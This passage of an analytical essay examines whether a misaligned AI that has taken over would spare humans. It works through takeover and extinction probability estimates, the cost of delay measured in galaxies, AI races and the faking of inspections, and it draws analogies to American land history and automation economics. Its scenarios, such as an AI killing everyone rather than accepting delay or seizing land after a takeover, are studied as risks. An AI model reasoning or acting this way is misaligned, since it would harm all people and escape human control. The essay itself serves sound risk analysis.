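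But 8 million stars is a tiny fraction of the reachable universe. If three galaxies become unreachable each year, and a galaxy has about 100 billion stars, the AI loses 8 million stars in about 14 minutes. It would therefore kill everyone rather than accept a month's delay.

| What the AI will give up for people | Longest delay it would accept |
| --- | --- |
| A billionth of its resources, however rich it is | about 5 years |
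| A trillionth of its resources, however rich it is | just under 2 days |
| Up to 8 million stars | about 14 minutes |

In the last row's case, a larger universe is worse for people. The more an AI could gain elsewhere, the more it would lose with each minute of delay, and its concern for people would not grow in proportion. The small-fraction argument therefore holds only if the AI judges a loss as a share of the total, rather than by its absolute size.

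People often think in shares, as when they give a tenth of their income to charity. One reason is that they get less out of each extra dollar as they get richer. An AI might also value its last galaxy much less than its first, and then it could easily give up part of a galaxy for Earth. If it valued every galaxy equally, it would wait a month for people only if it cared about them a great deal in absolute terms. Nobody knows which values training would produce.

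A concern can also be too small to act on. Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing extremely small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their other work. Deciding on and arranging something small can take more effort than doing it. This may be another reason why Arnault doesn't send out $77 cheques. An AI that was already planning a vast industrial expansion might find such details easier to handle, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that it would want to spare people and never act on it.

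### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt has gone further than most people in quantifying this. His estimates assume that misaligned AI systems have already taken effectively all power. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result of that takeover. He also counts some changes to people as death, such as rewiring someone's brain without consent so that they become a very different person.

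He begins with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then estimates a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, is competing with other AIs or fails to act on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, or about a 70 percent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough to protect people.

Greenblatt also gives a 30 percent chance that the AI cares about people much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on them. This would usually overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15, which raises the chance of protection to about 72 percent. He raises it a little further because some AIs might not want a rapid industrial expansion. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills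 everyone.

He then considers two other ways people might die.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people die on average |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if the expansion does not kill everyone | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |
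| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

The last figure combines a 25 percent chance that everyone dies with a 75 percent chance of outcomes in which, on average, about 35 percent of people die. Small motives to spare people do little to reduce deaths from the takeover, because an AI still fighting for power might gain much more than a billionth of its resources by killing people.

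The 85 percent matters most to the result. Greenblatt believes that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone as it expanded. He gives a 15 percent chance of such an AI, and his estimate for extinction through expansion is also 15 percent. If we assume that only an AI with no motive causes extinction in this way, the chance that humanity survives is

*q* × 0.96 × 0.95,

where *q* is the chance of at least a small motive and the other numbers are the chances of avoiding extinction from the other two causes.

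| Chance of at least a small motive | Resulting chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22%, which he puts at about 25% |
| 50% (the lowest that Christiano would accept) | 54% |
| 15% (the most that the commenter with the points example would give) | 86% |

By comparison, doubling Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that the AI deliberately kills everyone, from 4 to 8 percent, would raise the first result only from 22 to 26 percent.

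Greenblatt doesn't defend the 85 percent in any detail. He lists two possible motives, the AI's own preferences and payment by others, and says he ran out of time to discuss them. His 25 percent is therefore best read mainly as his estimate of how likely an AI is to care.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a much lower estimate. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from their book's online material, they write that we might survive but that AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, which would be the right warning even if a doctor might save the friend. They give no figure there, but their view is close to the last row of the table.

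John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt for a different reason in a 2026 reply. He expects either few deaths or almost total extermination. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were going to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to eliminate them. Societies also tend to hold up well under attack until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, after which deaths rise rapidly. He compares this split in outcomes with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board.

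Levin gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die, and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent do. These figures cover futures with and without an AI takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

His argument about resistance is a good reason to doubt that billions would die as an accidental by-product while the rest lived on undisturbed. The argument is weaker if people lose the ability to resist before they notice any danger. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI has effectively won more than two years before it kills anyone, and people still think it is on their side. An AI in that position could choose to move people into shelters without a war.

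Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses in galaxies. When today's AI systems defy people, he writes, they are usually hallucinating or playing a malicious character. If more powerful systems behave the same way, estimates of what a rational AI would give up may be of little use, whether they suggest that humans would survive or go extinct.

These disagreements matter less for policy than one might expect from how far apart the estimates are. Christiano says the probability of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent, and Greenblatt doesn't think moderate changes to his estimates should change what people do. In all of these scenarios, humans have lost control of their future, even if they survive.

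### Whether anyone else would pay

An AI that didn't care about people at all might still keep them alive if someone else made it worthwhile, which is one of the two motives Greenblatt identifies. For example, the AI might eventually meet aliens who would pay for living humans or copies of their minds. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but notes that this isn't what most people mean when they ask why an AI wouldn't just leave us alone.

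Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their AI systems, perhaps in another branch of the universe, could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity. These humans could then reward the AIs that treated the simulated humans kindly. A real AI that had just taken over could not be certain that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Philosophers call this kind of bargain acausal trade, because the parties never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do.

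An AI can expect to gain by sparing people even if it thinks it is very unlikely to be in a simulation. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it is being tested, and expects a reward worth a thousandth of the universe if it passes. The expected reward is a hundred-millionth of the universe, ten times the billionth it might lose by sparing people.

Both numbers are invented, however, and nobody has a good way to estimate them. Greenblatt notes that other beings may have better uses for their resources, and that the AI would have to care about such bargains. Those beings might also bargain for something different, or even threaten to have people harmed. The commenter who gave at most 15 percent for any motive attributed most of that, 5 to 10 percent, to aliens. The commenter argues that the aliens would have to miss humans in particular and not be satisfied with a trillion happy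 beings of some other kind.

Taos Pueblo recovered Blue Lake partly because it spent decades persuading outsiders who had votes in Washington. People living under a misaligned AI could not reach these hypothetical buyers or find out whether they existed.

### What people have done for wildlife

Christiano's claim that humans will make small sacrifices for creatures weaker than themselves is easier to check. According to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, protected areas covered 17.36 percent of the world's land and inland waters in August 2026, or 18.45 percent including other areas that people manage in ways that conserve nature. Down To Earth's *Protected areas expanding fast but failing to halt nature loss, studies warn* reports that international funding for protected areas came to just over $1.1 billion in 2024. That is roughly one part in 90,000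 of the world's annual economic output, or about 11,000 times the one-billionth share that an AI might have to give up.

On these figures, humans are easily generous enough for the small-fraction argument. Some of this spending is self-interested, since forests protect water supplies and parks attract tourists. But even if only a thousandth of it reflected concern for the animals themselves, that thousandth would still be more than a billionth of the world's output.

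People have been less willing to give up what full protection would require. Nearly 200 countries agreed in 2022 to protect 30 percent of the planet's land and waters by 2030, according to Mongabay's *Glimmers of promise for 30x30 goal* (2024). Only 8.52 percent of land was both protected and connected to other protected land, a connection animals need to move between areas. IUCN's *World must act faster to protect 30% of the planet* (2024) put the total for protected and conserved land at 17.6 percent in October 2024. If that total keeps growing at the rate it has since then, it will reach only about 20 percent by the end of 2030.

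Managing the protected areas of low- and middle-income countries under the 2022 agreement would cost an estimated $13.7 billion a year. International funding covers 6.5 percent of this, Down To Earth reports, and much of that money is for short-term projects, although parks need permanent staff. The full cost is about 1/7,000 of world output. Governments have promised to protect this land and could easily afford to, but most have more pressing things to spend money on.

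Protection can also end when someone finds another use for the land. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues searched legal records and found that governments in 73 countries had weakened the rules of a protected area, shrunk it or abolished it 3,749 times between 1892 and 2018. These changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and weakened the rules over another 1.66 million.

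Of the cases where Golden Kroner and colleagues knew the cause, 62 percent involved industrial-scale development such as mining, oil drilling, large farms or dams. Congress cut Yosemite National Park by 30 percent in 1905 to allow logging and mining. Most of the recent changes in Brazil made way for hydroelectric dams. Indigenous nations lost their land for much the same reasons.

Three facts make the total less alarming. The area that lost protection equals roughly 2.5 percent of the land that was protected in 2018. Governments later reversed 24 percent of the changes, and 67 percent of those in the Amazon countries. A single law often affected many parks, so there were fewer than 3,749 separate decisions behind the 3,749 cases. But many countries keep their legal records closed, and Golden Kroner and colleagues regard their totals as conservative. They also found that 78 percent of the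 cases dated from 2000 or later, though there were more protected areas to change by then.

Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge shows how a long record of protection can end. Over 30 years, 114 proposals to open it to oil and gas drilling failed. The oil industry's supporters needed only one to succeed, and Congress approved one in 2017.

An AI might be more consistent than Congress, whose members change every few years. If it cared slightly about people and could keep its goals fixed, it might never reconsider a decision to spare Earth for them. A government's concern for wildlife can weaken after one election and recover after another, as happened in the Amazon. But an AI that fixed its goals without any concern for people would not develop that concern later.

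The American records also show that people can preserve a place without preserving the way of life of those who used it. Of the 269 changes that Golden Kroner and colleagues count in the United States, 186 come from one 2016 National Park Service rule, which allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in national parks for traditional purposes if this did no significant harm. They list the rule as a weakening of protection because it relaxed limits on what people, including the tribes, could do in the parks.

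## One owner or many competing claimants

Reservations lost most of their land between 1887 and 1934, though taking it enlarged everyone else's holdings only slightly. People who spend a little to protect wildlife might seem likely to have passed up so small a gain. *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* (Butler and Gutmann) gives 136.4 million acres of Indian land in 1887 and 49.4 million in 1934. *Major Uses of Land in the United States, 2017* (Winters-Michaud, Haro and colleagues, 2024) puts the area of the contiguous states at 1,891 million acres, so the reservations' share fell from 7.2 percent to 2.6 percent. Other owners, including the government, gained 87 million acres, about 5 percent more than the 1,755 million they already had.

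Acreage only roughly measures what they gained, since some of the land was good and much of it was poor. Still, if one owner had held the rest of the country, it could have left the reservations of 1887 alone and had only about a twentieth less land.

There was no such owner. The 87 million acres would have made about 540,000 farms of 160 acres, and each farm would have been worth just as much to the family that got it if the country had been ten times larger.

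### The Proclamation of 1763

Before the United States existed, Britain had tried to keep settlers out of a much larger area. In October 1763, after winning a war against France, King George III reserved the land west of the Appalachian Mountains for Indigenous nations. *The Royal Proclamation of 1763*, which the Government of Canada reproduces, forbade colonists to buy land or settle there without royal permission and ordered those already there to leave. A nation that wanted to sell land could sell it only to the Crown or, in a few colonies, to the proprietors who governed them, and the sale had to take place at a public meeting of that nation.

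The Crown was thinking about the empire as a whole. According to Mount Vernon's *Proclamation Line of 1763*, officials feared that settlers would provoke another expensive war. An alliance of Indigenous nations had destroyed dozens of British forts that year. Officials also wanted colonists to stay within reach of British trade and government. These reasons were mostly selfish, but they favoured leaving the land alone.

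Many colonists crossed the line anyway, with few consequences. A family could clear a field and build a house without legal title. The Proclamation did more to restrain land companies, which needed title to sell land and could no longer get it from governors.

George Washington, then a Virginia landowner, planned to get around the rule. On September 17, 1767, he wrote to William Crawford, who lived near the frontier, asking him to find good land beyond the line and mark it so nobody else would settle there. Washington privately regarded the Proclamation as "a temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians" and expected it to lapse within a few years. Anyone who failed to mark out good land now, he wrote, "will never regain it". He told Crawford to keep the plan secret and pretend to be hunting game, because others might copy it.

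Washington worried that other colonists would claim western land before him, because he expected the Proclamation line to fail. The Proclamation encouraged this expectation by applying only "for the present", and people who acted on it made the line more likely to fail. Washington and other speculators also lobbied to move the boundary, and treaties in 1768 and 1770 shifted it west.

Washington's letter shows that competition could give even a wealthy man with plenty of land a reason to claim more immediately. One letter can't show how most settlers reasoned, and many probably wanted a farm and gave little thought to who might claim it next.

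### Why governments rarely stopped squatters

The United States kept much of the British policy. A 1790 law made land purchases from Indigenous nations invalid without a federal treaty, and squatting was illegal. As Kades explains in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the government faced a collective action problem, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. A squatter got a farm, but if the nation that owned the land retaliated, it might attack people many miles away, and taxpayers elsewhere would pay for the war.

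A squatter received all of the gain (*g* in the earlier inequality, *g* > *c* + *p*) but bore only part of the expense (*c*). Squatting could therefore benefit the squatter even when the country as a whole lost by it.

Officials did not make the penalty, *p*, large enough, partly because they lacked soldiers. The frontier was hundreds of miles long, and settlers often came back a few days after the troops left. General Josiah Harmar removed squatters from the Ohio Valley in 1785, but some returned even after his men had destroyed their houses and fields three times. Harmar told Washington that the effort was hopeless.

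Officials were also unwilling to use some of the methods they had. In 1817 the War Department rejected Andrew Jackson's proposal to seize squatters' cattle and horses, saying the government had no authority to take them. Kades thinks the threat might have worked, since animals were most of what these families owned. A land official in St. Louis warned that not even five militiamen would march against intruders on public land, because many people felt these settlers had earned the land by living through the frontier wars.

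The government was also lenient because squatters were useful to it. They formed a cheap militia, spread disease and thinned the game that Indigenous nations hunted, all of which pressured those nations to sell their land. Kades suggests that the government also wanted a reputation for protecting everyone on the frontier, so that more people would move there.

Squatters became harder to remove as their numbers grew. Carlos and colleagues explain that surveys were slow and that many families could not afford land even after the government put it up for sale. In 1820 the smallest plot for sale was 80 acres and cost at least $100 in cash, or about 100 days of a farm worker's wages in Massachusetts. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and squatters gained political influence. Congress first let particular groups of squatters buy the land they occupied,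 then extended this right to squatters generally in 1830 and made it permanent in 1841. These laws rewarded people who had settled illegally and encouraged others to do so.

Settlers also had less reason to avoid a fight when someone else would do the fighting. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* attributes this argument to Anderson and McChesney, the economists who compared the numbers of treaties and battles. Before the war with Mexico in the 1840s, settlers who wanted Indigenous land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they tended to seek peaceful solutions. In the three decades after 1840, when a standing army took over much of the fighting, battles outnumbered treaties.

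The army may not have caused the whole change, because settlers were also moving onto the Great Plains, where some nations were militarily strong. But the timing fits the rest of the evidence about squatting, since people were more willing to risk war when others would pay for it.

### When Americans acted together

Kades warns against overstating the government's weakness. The government was much better at preventing private purchases of Indigenous land than at preventing squatting. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the United States could acquire such land. Enforcing this rule took no soldiers because officials and courts only had to refuse to recognise a private buyer's title.

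The rule kept Americans from bidding against each other. The government usually paid less than two cents an acre for land east of the Mississippi and charged settlers about two dollars. Coordination helps the people who coordinate get what they want. Americans wanted cheap land, so solving this collective action problem left Indigenous nations worse off.

Weak enforcement is also a poor explanation for much of the land lost after 1887. Congress passed the allotment laws, and by 1903 it could dispose of surplus land without a tribe's consent. Legally, Congress was close to being the hypothetical single owner in the small-fraction argument.

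But members of Congress did not have to act like a single owner. A senator from Dakota could win votes by opening a reservation there, and few of the people who would lose the land could vote against him. Congress also opened reservations through separate bills, so it seldom had to decide how much of the country Indigenous nations should keep. Claimants who had once raced each other across a boundary could now compete for Congress's favour.

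This is an inference from how Congress worked, and some members also believed in assimilation for its own sake. The evidence that competing claimants drove the losses is therefore strongest for squatting before 1871. For the allotment era, competition among claimants better explains why so few politicians resisted allotment than why reformers wanted it.

### A race between AI systems

In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar way AIs might fail to spare humans even if they slightly wanted to. This would require several AIs to be competing in a huge industrial race and unable to coordinate. Any AI that tried to spare humans would also have to give up a substantial fraction of its own resources. Greenblatt adds that a fast expansion would happen even if only some of the AIs wanted one, unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them.

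A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 AI-run firms of equal size surround an enclave of 100 plots, with one plot next to each firm. A firm that builds on the plot next to it becomes 1 percent richer. Each firm cares somewhat about the people in the enclave and would give up 3 percent of its wealth to keep the whole enclave intact, or 0.03 percent for each plot.

A firm that decides alone compares a gain of 1 percent with a loss it values at 0.03 percent, so it builds. The other firms do the same, and the enclave disappears. Every firm is then 1 percent richer but has lost something it valued at 3 percent.

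If one AI with the same values owned all 100 firms, it would leave the enclave alone, because the most it would give up to spare the enclave (*m*, 3 percent) is three times what it would have to give up (*f*, 1 percent). The separate firms have the same *m* and *f* but destroy the enclave, because none of them can save more than one plot by holding back.

A firm that cared much more might leave its plot alone even if the others built on theirs. If building brought a single gain of 1 percent, this firm would stay about 1 percent smaller than its rivals, which it could probably survive. It would fall much further behind if the gain kept recurring. Suppose 90 firms refrain, and each of the other 10 grows an extra 1 percent every month by building:

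| Years | Size of a firm that refrains, compared with one that builds | Share of all wealth held by the 90 that refrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 49% | 81% |
| 12 | 24% | 68% |
| 24 | 6% | 34% |
| 40 | 1% | 7% |

The firms that refrain from building hold most of the wealth for about 18 years. They could use it to stop the others, but this becomes harder the longer they wait, much as squatters became harder to remove as they gained votes. Eventually the firms that build could take the remaining plots too.

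A recurring gain is a strong assumption, because a plot of land normally adds to a firm's capacity only once. The gain would recur if the firms that built on human land kept finding more of it to use, or if they ignored a heat limit that the others obeyed.

Heat would also be harder to control than land. If 100 firms together released 1,200 TW of heat, enough to warm Earth by about 2 K, any one of them stopping completely would lower the eventual warming by only about 0.02 K.

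An AI also loses more from a delay when it has rivals. Without them, it might lose less than a billionth of its resources by waiting a month. But if AI economies double every year, one that pauses for a month while its rivals keep growing will be about 5.6 percent smaller than they are from then on. Nearly all the galaxies would still be reachable, but its rivals would get more of them. If the first AI to arrive at a galaxy kept it, the AI that paused could lose a much larger part of its share.

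### Coordination, a single AI and the size of the sacrifice

Superintelligences might coordinate far better than settlers did. There could be a handful of them instead of hundreds of thousands of families. They might be copies of the same system, or they might be able to inspect each other's goals before making an agreement. An AI could also spot a rival's new factory from orbit more easily than anyone could find a squatter's cabin in a forest. These are good reasons to doubt that a race would last long, but an AI might fake what it showed to inspectors, and a very fast race would leave little time to negotiate.

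An agreement would make it much easier for one concerned AI to protect people. Suppose it holds 1 percent of all resources, and sparing Earth would require the AIs to give up a billionth of the total. It could compensate all the others with about a ten-millionth of what it owns. In the toy example, where the enclave's land is worth 1 percent of the total, the same AI would have to give up nearly everything it had.

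But while an agreement would remove the pressure to race, it wouldn't give the AIs a reason to spare anyone. If none of them cared about people, it might only help them divide Earth more efficiently, as *Johnson v. M'Intosh* helped Americans buy land cheaply. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, the rival AIs merge into one that still kills almost everyone.

If a single AI already dominated, no rival could outgrow it, and whether people survived would depend on its motives and how much it would give up by sparing them. It would resemble a settler society only if its many copies had separate goals, for example if the copy managing each region tried to maximise that region's output.

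The sacrifices also differ greatly in size, since five percent is 50 million times as much as a billionth. A billionth of the land that others held in 1887 was about 1.75 acres, slightly more than the smallest reservation today, a California cemetery. A government could care very little about a people and still leave them that much. The American losses therefore show little about whether a single AI would refuse to make such a tiny sacrifice.

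Being a smaller share of the country has not reliably protected land in the United States, though. The 2,422 acres at Oak Flat are about one part in 780,000 of the contiguous states, and Congress still gave them to a mining company. Their copper makes them a larger share of the country's wealth than of its area. The company wanted that particular deposit, which would have been worth as much in a larger country.

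American history is thus most informative about a future in which many AIs of similar strength compete, each can use human land or release heat without the others' consent, and no authority can punish them. It would also be fairly informative if the AIs had a common government that depended on their support, as Congress depended on settlers' votes. It is least informative about one patient AI whose copies all share its goals, because that AI would compare Earth with everything else it could have. Squatters had no reason to make that comparison, and Congress seldom did.

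Even if one AI ended up in control, robot economies might compete first, and the heat they produced might kill people before it took control, even if it would have spared them.

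## Whether humans could keep land by trade or ownership

People might not need an AI to care about them if they could pay for the land and energy they live on, either with wages or with income from things they already own. They would have to pay more for the land than the AI economy would pay to use it for something else.

### What comparative advantage promises

People who expect wages to survive often appeal to comparative advantage, Ricardo's finding about the gains from trade. Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight, which MIRI republished, illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

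| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But it gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, then swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries end up with 30 of each. Trade saves Freedonia an hour of work and Sylvania five.

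Yudkowsky's objection that one side can gain more by taking land than by trading applies here too. Freedonia gains only one hour from the trade. If it could save two hours by putting its own workers on Sylvania's land, it would do better to take the land, as long as taking it used less than an hour of labor. Yudkowsky adds that once cars arrived, a horse's work didn't always pay for its hay.

Comparative advantage does offer some protection to people who keep their land. Sylvania can always refuse to trade and make everything itself in 50 hours, so it never has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off. Similarly, a village that owned its fields could ignore the AI economy and feed itself. People without land would have to buy food with whatever they could earn.

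### Wages and rents when machines can do any job

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works out what might happen to wages once AI can replace people in every job, including physical work. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>.

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. AI workers count as labour because they can do whatever people can. Investment can add labour and capital but not land.

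In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output, which is *aY*/*L*. Likewise, the rent on a unit of land is *cY*/*W*. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold, output grows by a factor of *n*<sup>1−*c*</sup>, which is less than *n*. Each worker has less land, so the wage falls by a factor of *n*<sup>*c*</sup>, while rent rises by a factor of *n*<sup>1−*c*</sup>.

Suppose, for example, that labour receives 60 percent of output, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent:

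| Change in the economy | Wage, compared with before | Rent, compared with before | Land that a wage can rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times the labour | 6% | 63 times | a thousandth as much |
| 1,000 times the labour and capital | 50% | 500 times | a thousandth as much |
| The same, with technology twice as good | 100% | 1,000 times | a thousandth as much |

The last column never changes because the wage divided by the rent is *aW*/*cL*, which doesn't depend on technology or capital. Better technology can restore wages in this model, but it raises rents by the same proportion. In the bottom row, a worker could afford as many manufactured goods as before but only a thousandth as much land. This matters a great deal to anyone who depends on food grown in fields. Technology that produced more food per acre would help, as would food made in factories, but the formula has no separate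 term for either.

The top row resembles what Barnett thinks could happen early on, if AI workers multiplied faster than railways and factories. He also thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, land scarcity would push wages down, as it did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

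In those centuries, starvation limited how far wages could fall. When they were too low to buy food, some workers died and employers had to pay the rest more. AI workers need electricity instead of food, and would keep working at wages on which a person would starve. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

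In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell finds that wages reliably fall only if AI is a near-perfect substitute for people and a shortage of something like land stops output from keeping pace with labour and capital. Trammell considers the second effect weak at present, since natural resources receive a small share of output. The example above supports this, because technology only had to double to offset a thousandfold increase in labour and capital. If land received 5 percent of output instead of 10, a 41 percent improvement would be enough.

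Barnett replied that he had identified almost the same conditions. He and Trammell differ mainly over how likely those conditions are. Land's small share of output today does not reliably predict its share once the economy has covered most of the planet, so Trammell's objection is strongest for the early years.

### The cost of replacing a worker

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) predicts that wages will hold up better. In the model, AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. A person who does a job frees the computers that would otherwise have done it. Wages therefore settle at the cost of that computing, or somewhat below it for work that nobody finds worth automating.

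Wages then stop growing while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would add less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> to that total.

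Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI, because some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not accept less elsewhere. The argument holds only if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if production also needs land, the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

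Barnett and Restrepo therefore differ mainly on land. Barnett treats its supply as fixed and expects this to lower wages eventually, while Restrepo leaves land out of the main model and expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Restrepo adds that even without this expansion, wages and land rents together would still rise, so people would be better off collectively, provided they owned the land.

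Restrepo's estimates for the brain also allow a rough test of whether workers could outbid machines for the land that feeds them. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm on that area would produce about 20 kilowatts on average, at the 10 watts per square metre used earlier. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 700 watts, so matching a brain would take 7 to 700 kilowatts.

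At the low end, the plot could power almost three replacements for the person it feeds, who would probably be outbid. At the high end, it could power only about a thirty-fifth of a replacement, and growing food for a human worker would be a good use of the land. The test leaves out the price of the chips, and including it would favour people. It also assumes that every job needs a whole brain's worth of computing, which unrealistically favours people. If chips became 35 times as efficient, which takes a little over five doublings, machines would win even at the high end. Human workers might therefore keep the land at first but lose it later.

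### Living on rent and investments

Wages are only one kind of income, so Barnett does not conclude that people will starve. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would make most people much richer even as wages collapsed, with people living on investments, rent and government payments. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

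All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making it sound attractive. But their economic reasoning is sound for people who own something. In the earlier example, the rent an owner received rose 500-fold while wages halved. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, though they think this risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

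Owners would still have to choose between growing food on a field and renting it out for solar panels. Someone with a hectare could keep a fifth of it for food and live very well on the rent from the other four fifths. But someone with only enough land to feed themselves would have no rent to collect, so a tax based on the land's market value could force them to sell, as property tax did to some owners of allotments.

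All of this depends on someone enforcing the owners' titles. Qatar's citizens are a small minority of the workforce, but their government commands the police and the army. Barnett and colleagues expect governments to go on taxing the rich and paying pensions. A misaligned superintelligence that held all the power would also control the courts that decide who owns what. The 500-fold increase in rents that made the owners rich would also put them in more danger, because it would raise the gain from taking their land (*g* in the earlier inequality).

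AIs might uphold humans' property rights to protect their own. If a court let one AI seize a human's farm, another AI might worry about losing its data centre. That is a good reason for AIs to want property law, but they could agree on a law that protected only AIs. Americans had a similar double standard. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that no country loved property more keenly than the United States, yet the US army had recently forced the Cherokee off their land in Georgia.

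### Taxing people instead of taking everything

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that even a superintelligence with no regard for people could gain by leaving them something. The argument builds on the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators. A ruler who expects to stay in power has a reason to tax moderately, because people who lose everything will produce less next year.

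In Thompson's main example, the AI wants zinc that people produce. Let *S* be the zinc it gets in the first year by seizing everything, *s* the smaller amount it can seize in each later year, and *T* the amount it could collect every year as a tax. Let *δ* be the value it places on next year's zinc relative to this year's, which is close to 1 for a patient AI. Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and seizing everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore prefers to tax if

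*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 5 and *T* is 30, the AI taxes people as long as *δ* is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

This model is about what people produce and says little about the ground they stand on. It assumes that the AI gets less zinc once people lose the incentive to work, and Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why the AI would want their output at all. But the AI might be able to remove the people and put its own machines on the land. Suppose this brought in the equivalent of 50 units of zinc a year from the second year onwards:

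| Value of next year relative to this year (*δ*) | Tax people forever | Seize their output each year | Seize their output, then use the land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 550 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 5,050 |

Patience can lead an AI to protect people so that they keep producing, but if the cleared land would yield more each year than the tax, no value of *δ* makes taxing the better choice. The tax can't exceed what people produce, and by Restrepo's reasoning, their work is worth at most the cost of the computing that would replace it. The protection Thompson describes would therefore last only while the AI gained more from taxing people than from using their land for machines.

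Thompson also considers an AI with equally strong rivals. People could move to whichever AI took the least from them, so each would have a reason to take less. This helps if the AIs are competing for people's work, but an AI that wanted the land would benefit from people leaving.

In another case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough for themselves until the AI paid them in advance for more, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. They couldn't withhold land this way, since it already exists. Thompson concludes that full-scale predation can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But an AI that wants the land for itself could take it even if it were perfectly patient.

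Thompson suggests that people might also pay an AI to limit the harm it did them, even if it didn't want their output. The price could be enormous if the AI expected to reach other galaxies, because it would lose about 25 billion stars by delaying a month. To buy that delay, people would have to offer something the AI valued as much as those stars, which they probably couldn't do unless they already owned part of whatever it expected to gain in space.

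### When Americans bought land and when they fought for it

In "Raid or Trade?", which the International Center for Law & Economics discusses, Anderson and McChesney asked why settlers and Indigenous nations turned from treaties to war when both could gain by avoiding it.

The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* reports the argument that people compared the cost of fighting with the cost of bargaining. Bargaining was easier in the East, where many nations farmed land that their neighbours recognised as theirs. On the Plains, nations that followed the bison found it harder to enforce a claim to a particular area, so buyers had more trouble working out whom to pay. The standing army took over much of the fighting from settlers and gave professional soldiers a career interest in war.

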